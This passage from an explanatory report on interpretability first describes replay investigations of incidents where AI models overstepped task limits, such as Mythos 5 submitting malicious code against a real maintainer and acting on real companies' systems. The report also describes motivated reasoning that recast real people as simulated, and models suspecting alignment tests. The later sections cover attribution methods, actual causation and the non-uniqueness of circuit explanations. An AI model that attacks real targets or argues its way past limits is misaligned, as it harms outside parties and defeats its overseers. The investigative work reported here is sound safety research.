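| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits, just before the next action | Stopped 90% of the time, compared with 0% without it |
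| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Still acted on the target 67% of the time, compared with 69% without it |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access wasn't permitted | Acted on the target 23% of the time, mostly just reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted on the target |

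Hints that the network was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote far more than what it did. At one decision point, they raised the share of continuations saying the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went on to act outside the test network stayed at about 45%. Permission was the important factor for Opus 4.7, which had mistaken a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name. Its reasoning already acknowledged that the company's website was real.

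Replays can also show how much of a single outcome was luck. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after finding the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within 10 actions only 5.5% of the time. With a fictitious company name, it never stopped. The real name seems to have been necessary for the model to stop, but it usually wasn't enough. Nobody could have learned this from the original transcript, because it contains only one outcome.

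Anthropic also looked for clues in the models' activations, using the natural language autoencoders described earlier. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that it was real. The company treats this as weak evidence because these descriptions can contain invented details.

### What the UK AISI replays found

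In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the UK AISI incident from a summary instead of the full transcript. On long tasks, software often replaces earlier text with a summary to stay within the model's length limit. The researchers created such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and ran 25 continuations for each number of statements. They also asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person.

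With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task's limits. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every continuation, even with all 16 statements. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 continuations. As in some of Anthropic's replays, the instruction changed the model's behaviour much more than evidence did.

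The original summary had used misleading words such as "persona" for real people. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral terms before starting their replays, and Mythos 5 still attacked. The misleading words may have contributed to the original attack, but the replays suggest they weren't necessary for it. Comparing the original runs also weakens the explanation that faulty instructions made the agent overstep its limits. UK AISI found that such instructions had led the agent to believe in some runs that no permitted solution existed, but in other runs it overstepped the limits even with the instructions it needed.

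Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model settles on whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than any other model they tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason.

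None of these edited replays is an exact rerun. Simulated tools may respond differently from real ones, and a model may behave differently if it detects the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it so often suspected a simulation. The replayed text also contains harmful steps the model had already taken, which may make further harmful steps more likely. The results therefore measure how often a model takes a whole action, which can be hundreds of tokens long, in nearly the same situation.

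The researchers also tested whether the behaviour extended beyond one transcript. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while three later Claude models did so in 1% or less. However, the later models suspected an alignment test much more often, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

### From the replays back to training

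Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms of this reasoning appeared in 1.7% to 3.4% of the training episodes Anthropic checked, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards weren't directly encouraging them.

Anthropic found one likely contributor. It had left out some training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a version saved midway through, using a wider set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. The goblin investigation lacked a retraining experiment of this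 kind, but even this experiment explains a tendency rather than a particular action.

Investigations like these have begun to change research priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes "a growing need for forensic investigation, root-cause analysis" and clear public communication about why models misbehave. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now puts more weight on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is concern that models will do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. If that continues, saved transcripts will contain less of the evidence these investigations relied on, and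 investigators will depend more on activations.

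## When several explanations fit the same token

Even with a full record of activations, an investigator may find several explanations of one token that all pass the usual tests. Sometimes several processes in the model were each sufficient to produce the token. In other cases, the tests are too weak to separate a right explanation from a wrong one. Further interventions can often rule out some explanations, but most interventions need new forward passes.

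### When either of two signals is enough

The attribution graph for "Austin" contained two routes from "Dallas", one through "Texas" and one direct. Suppose both were active and either would have been enough to produce "Austin". This is the overdetermination described earlier. Removing either route alone would leave the token unchanged, so testing one route at a time would reveal no cause, even though removing both would change the token.

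Shapley values, which come from game theory, always divide the credit. As in the earlier comparison with integrated gradients, we add the routes one at a time and average over both orders:

| Order | Added by the "Texas" route | Added by the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" route first | 1 | 0 |
| Direct route first | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **½** | **½** |

Each route would also average ½ if "Austin" required both, because whichever route came second would add 1. We therefore can't tell from a Shapley value of ½ whether the token would have changed without that route.

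### Actual causes

Philosophers call the causes of one particular event its actual causes. (They also speak of "token causality", but "token" there means a single event, not a piece of text.) The best-known formal account comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It describes a situation as a set of variables, with an equation for how each depends on the others. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if

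1. both of them happened;
2. the outcome would not have happened without the event, while we hold some other variables at chosen values;
3. no smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

The versions of the account differ mainly in which values we may choose. The original version, in *Causes and Explanations*, allows values that never occurred, with some restrictions. If we switch off the direct route, the "Texas" route makes the difference, and vice versa, so each route counts as a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows only values that did occur. Neither route is then a cause by itself, but the pair is. If "Austin" required both routes, each would be a cause by itself. The 2015 version therefore gives different results in the two situations, while Shapley values are the same in both.

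The account also handles backup causes. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. The bottle would still have broken without her throw. But Billy's rock didn't in fact hit the intact bottle, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause and Billy's isn't.

The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 fit this pattern. We can hold the backup heads at their original outputs, remove the name movers, and see whether "Alice" still leads. If we also hold every other component and the normalisation scale fixed, we need only arithmetic on saved activations. In the earlier invented example, "Alice" led by 3.1, and the two name movers contributed 2.0 and 1.5 to that lead. Removing either one leaves a positive lead, but removing both gives 3.1 − 3.5 = −0.4, so the pair passes the second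 condition. A component that fails this calculation could still be a cause if we held fewer of the other components fixed, but checking this requires recomputing part of the network.

The account requires more than a list of contributions. We need all the equations, which the weights supply, and we have to decide for ourselves which variables to include. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started alone. With only those two variables, each is part of a cause. If we add variables for how the fire started (lightning only, match only, or both), the lightning and the match each become a cause by themselves. What counts as a cause of a token could likewise depend on whether we divide the model into layers, heads or neurons.

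Finding every actual cause also takes a lot of computation. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method guaranteed to find them all. In the worst case, the computation it needs grows exponentially, and its tests on random networks used at most 15 on/off variables. GPT-2 small, by comparison, has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets.

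It isn't clear how often language models contain the simple either-or case, in which several causes are active at once and each is sufficient. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found backups in large language models, but not yet this case. When parts have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one part still measurably changes the score, even if the token stays the same.

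### A theorem about scores that add up

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably show how a model responds to a change in its input. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a blank input or the training data.
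- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Plain gradients don't.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, with some of the baseline outside the range we are asking about. The second is that the class of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour inside that range with linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

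Suppose we want to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, and we see only the feature's score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any rule we use to decide,

worst-case chance of recognising a rise + worst-case chance of recognising a fall ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives exactly 1. The same limit applies to any other pair of local behaviours, such as reacting to a feature and ignoring it.

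A model with one feature shows why. Let the feature's actual value be 1 and its baseline 0. Completeness then fixes the score as the output at 1 minus the output at 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Effect of a small increase from 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Output rises | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | Output falls | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | Output rises | −2 |

A and B have the same score but respond in opposite ways. A and C respond in the same way, but their scores have opposite signs. For models with many features, the proof uses examples that depend on only one feature, and linearity reduces these to the case in the table.

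The theorem covers the worst case over all the models in a class, so it doesn't show that a score is wrong for any particular trained network. Training might produce mostly networks whose scores are informative. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks, none of them language models, on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing on almost every task. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

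The theorem also doesn't fit words well. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few separate values, but a word that is either present or deleted has only two. Even so, the Shapley example above shows that the scores for words can add up to the right total and still give the wrong answer.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) later gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. The theorem concerns agreement between models, so it matters less for a token that came from one fixed model.

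### What direct queries can answer

Some local questions do have reliable answers. The gradient shows whether a small enough change to a feature affects the output. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend trying them directly.

To test whether a model reacts to a feature, we can try random values near the actual one and check whether the output moves. If the model ignores the feature, this test never gives a false alarm. Suppose instead that the output changes by at least *ε* somewhere within a distance *δ*, and never changes faster than *L* per unit of the feature. After *n* queries,

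chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − 2*ε* ÷ (*L* × *δ*))ⁿ

With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five queries give a chance of about 92%. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features can change together. For ten features and similar values, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

Testing the effect of deleting one sentence from the prompt takes one query, but testing every combination of ten sentences could take 1,023. Each query is a new forward pass, so someone who has only a record can't use the most dependable way around the theorem.

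### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers call an explanation identifiable if the evidence and the rules for judging it leave only one candidate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. In its main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

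A search of the network's subnetworks found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. The neurons in each one could be labelled as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in an average of 536 ways consistent with the activations. A second search worked in the other direction, starting from two ways to build XOR out of simpler gates. Both matched the network perfectly under interventions, in 159 places altogether.

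Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so a model trained on many tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

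These explanations had to fit the network's behaviour on every input. A circuit that gives the right output on every input also gives it on any one of them, so there are at least as many candidate explanations for a single output.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 on the Alice and Bob task. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing them. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet with either set GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one every time.

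Removing either set from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, although most of the other set was still in place, so the two sets aren't simply backups for each other. Both may depend on the 96 connections they share, or other connections may interfere. Even if a set can do the task with everything else at zero, the model may not have used it to choose "Alice" in an ordinary run.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies single answers. It builds on a demonstration by Goodfire in which removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and tried all 4,096 combinations of them, replacing the chosen neurons' values with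 those from a question about the first step only.

Replacing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the first-step answer on 28 of 32 questions, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Replacing just a few of the 12 was usually enough. On 17 of those 28 questions, replacing either of two groups with no neurons in common reversed the preference. A test for difference-makers therefore finds several causes here, whereas it finds none in the either-or case. An investigator who stopped at the first group would miss the others. Separate groups were more common when the model's original lead was below 4 logits (13 of 15 questions, compared with 4 of the other 13), though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

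Explanations can also fail to carry over between similar prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task and found that each variant's circuit also worked on the other in only 43 pairs. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of attention heads and MLPs are consistent but similar across unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons are task-specific but inconsistent.

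### Whether one explanation is enough

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to help us predict or control the model. For example, when critics raised the problem described earlier with patching a single direction, defenders replied that the method still predicted and changed the output. Similarly, Chen, Jin and colleagues regard each circuit as one valid account among many and don't think their results invalidate the search for circuits.

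This is a good answer for someone who wants to stop a model from writing a certain token, because they can use any group of neurons that works. It is less useful for someone who has to say which component or instruction was responsible. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies explanations that become part of a regulatory filing. Its circuit evidence changed under seven defensible choices in the analysis, and the resulting circuits weren't interchangeable.

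Preferring the simplest explanation helps only a little. Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more neuron than a different explanation. They suggest stricter tests that also require a reason for leaving each part out.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested so many spots that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

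Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a classification, are one example. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some of these maps still looked plausible after they had randomised the network's weights. Much of such a map's appearance must therefore come from the image, not from anything the network learned. Language models have the same problem. A simple classifier using the activations of an untrained BERT language model could tell positive from negative film reviews more accurately than chance.

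The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and compare the scores:

*p* = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of randomised copies)

A small *p* means random networks rarely produce such a good explanation. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

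*Dead Salmons* compares what classifiers can read from a trained model's activations with what they can read from 100 randomized copies. For film reviews, classifiers beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer gave significantly better results than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers gave significantly better results. For the locations of places, the final layers of a small Pythia model gave clearly better results than copies with the same word embeddings but random layers. Much of the information was already in the embeddings and survived the random layers, so the useful measure is how much the trained layers add.

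The same comparison could test an explanation of one token. If a method also ranks "Alice" first in copies of the model with randomised weights, the ranking may reflect the word's position or repetition rather than anything the model learned. Attention flow would probably fail this test, because it almost always ranked tokens from earliest to latest. The test requires new forward passes on the prompt through the randomised copies, but not through the original weights.

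An explanation that beats random networks isn't necessarily unique. *Dead Salmons* illustrates this with a circuit in which two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Three explanations reproduce its behaviour: A alone, B alone, or both. Preferring the smallest still leaves a tie between A and B. But if we set the input to 0 and force A to 1, the output becomes 1, which "B alone" can't explain. Forcing B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way. This is the denoising form of activation patching, and it works here because we know where to intervene. In a large network we usually don't, so the recommendation is to report all the explanations that still fit, with their uncertainty.

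### When methods disagree about the same output

Attribution methods can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. Take two signals, *a* and *b*, both equal to 1, and compare two ways to combine them:

either is enough: output = the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*

both are needed: output = the larger of 0 and *a* + *b* − 1

The output is 1 in both cases. With a baseline of 0, each signal gets these scores:

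| Method | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one signal | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

The two complete methods agree but can't distinguish the cases. The other two methods do distinguish them, but assign no credit to either signal in the first case.

Yavuz found that two ways of testing the same neurons in Qwen3-0.6B gave very different results. The model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the correct option's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. This result also held for reworded and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed.

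The neurons had nearly the same values on every question. They typically differed from their averages by 0.12, while their typical size was 2.53. The model needed this steady signal to answer well, but the signal seems to have carried no information about the particular city. Setting the neurons to zero tests whether the model needed their output at all, while swapping in values from another question tests whether it needed the values specific to this one. The second test comes closer to explaining why the model chose Paris over Stockholm.
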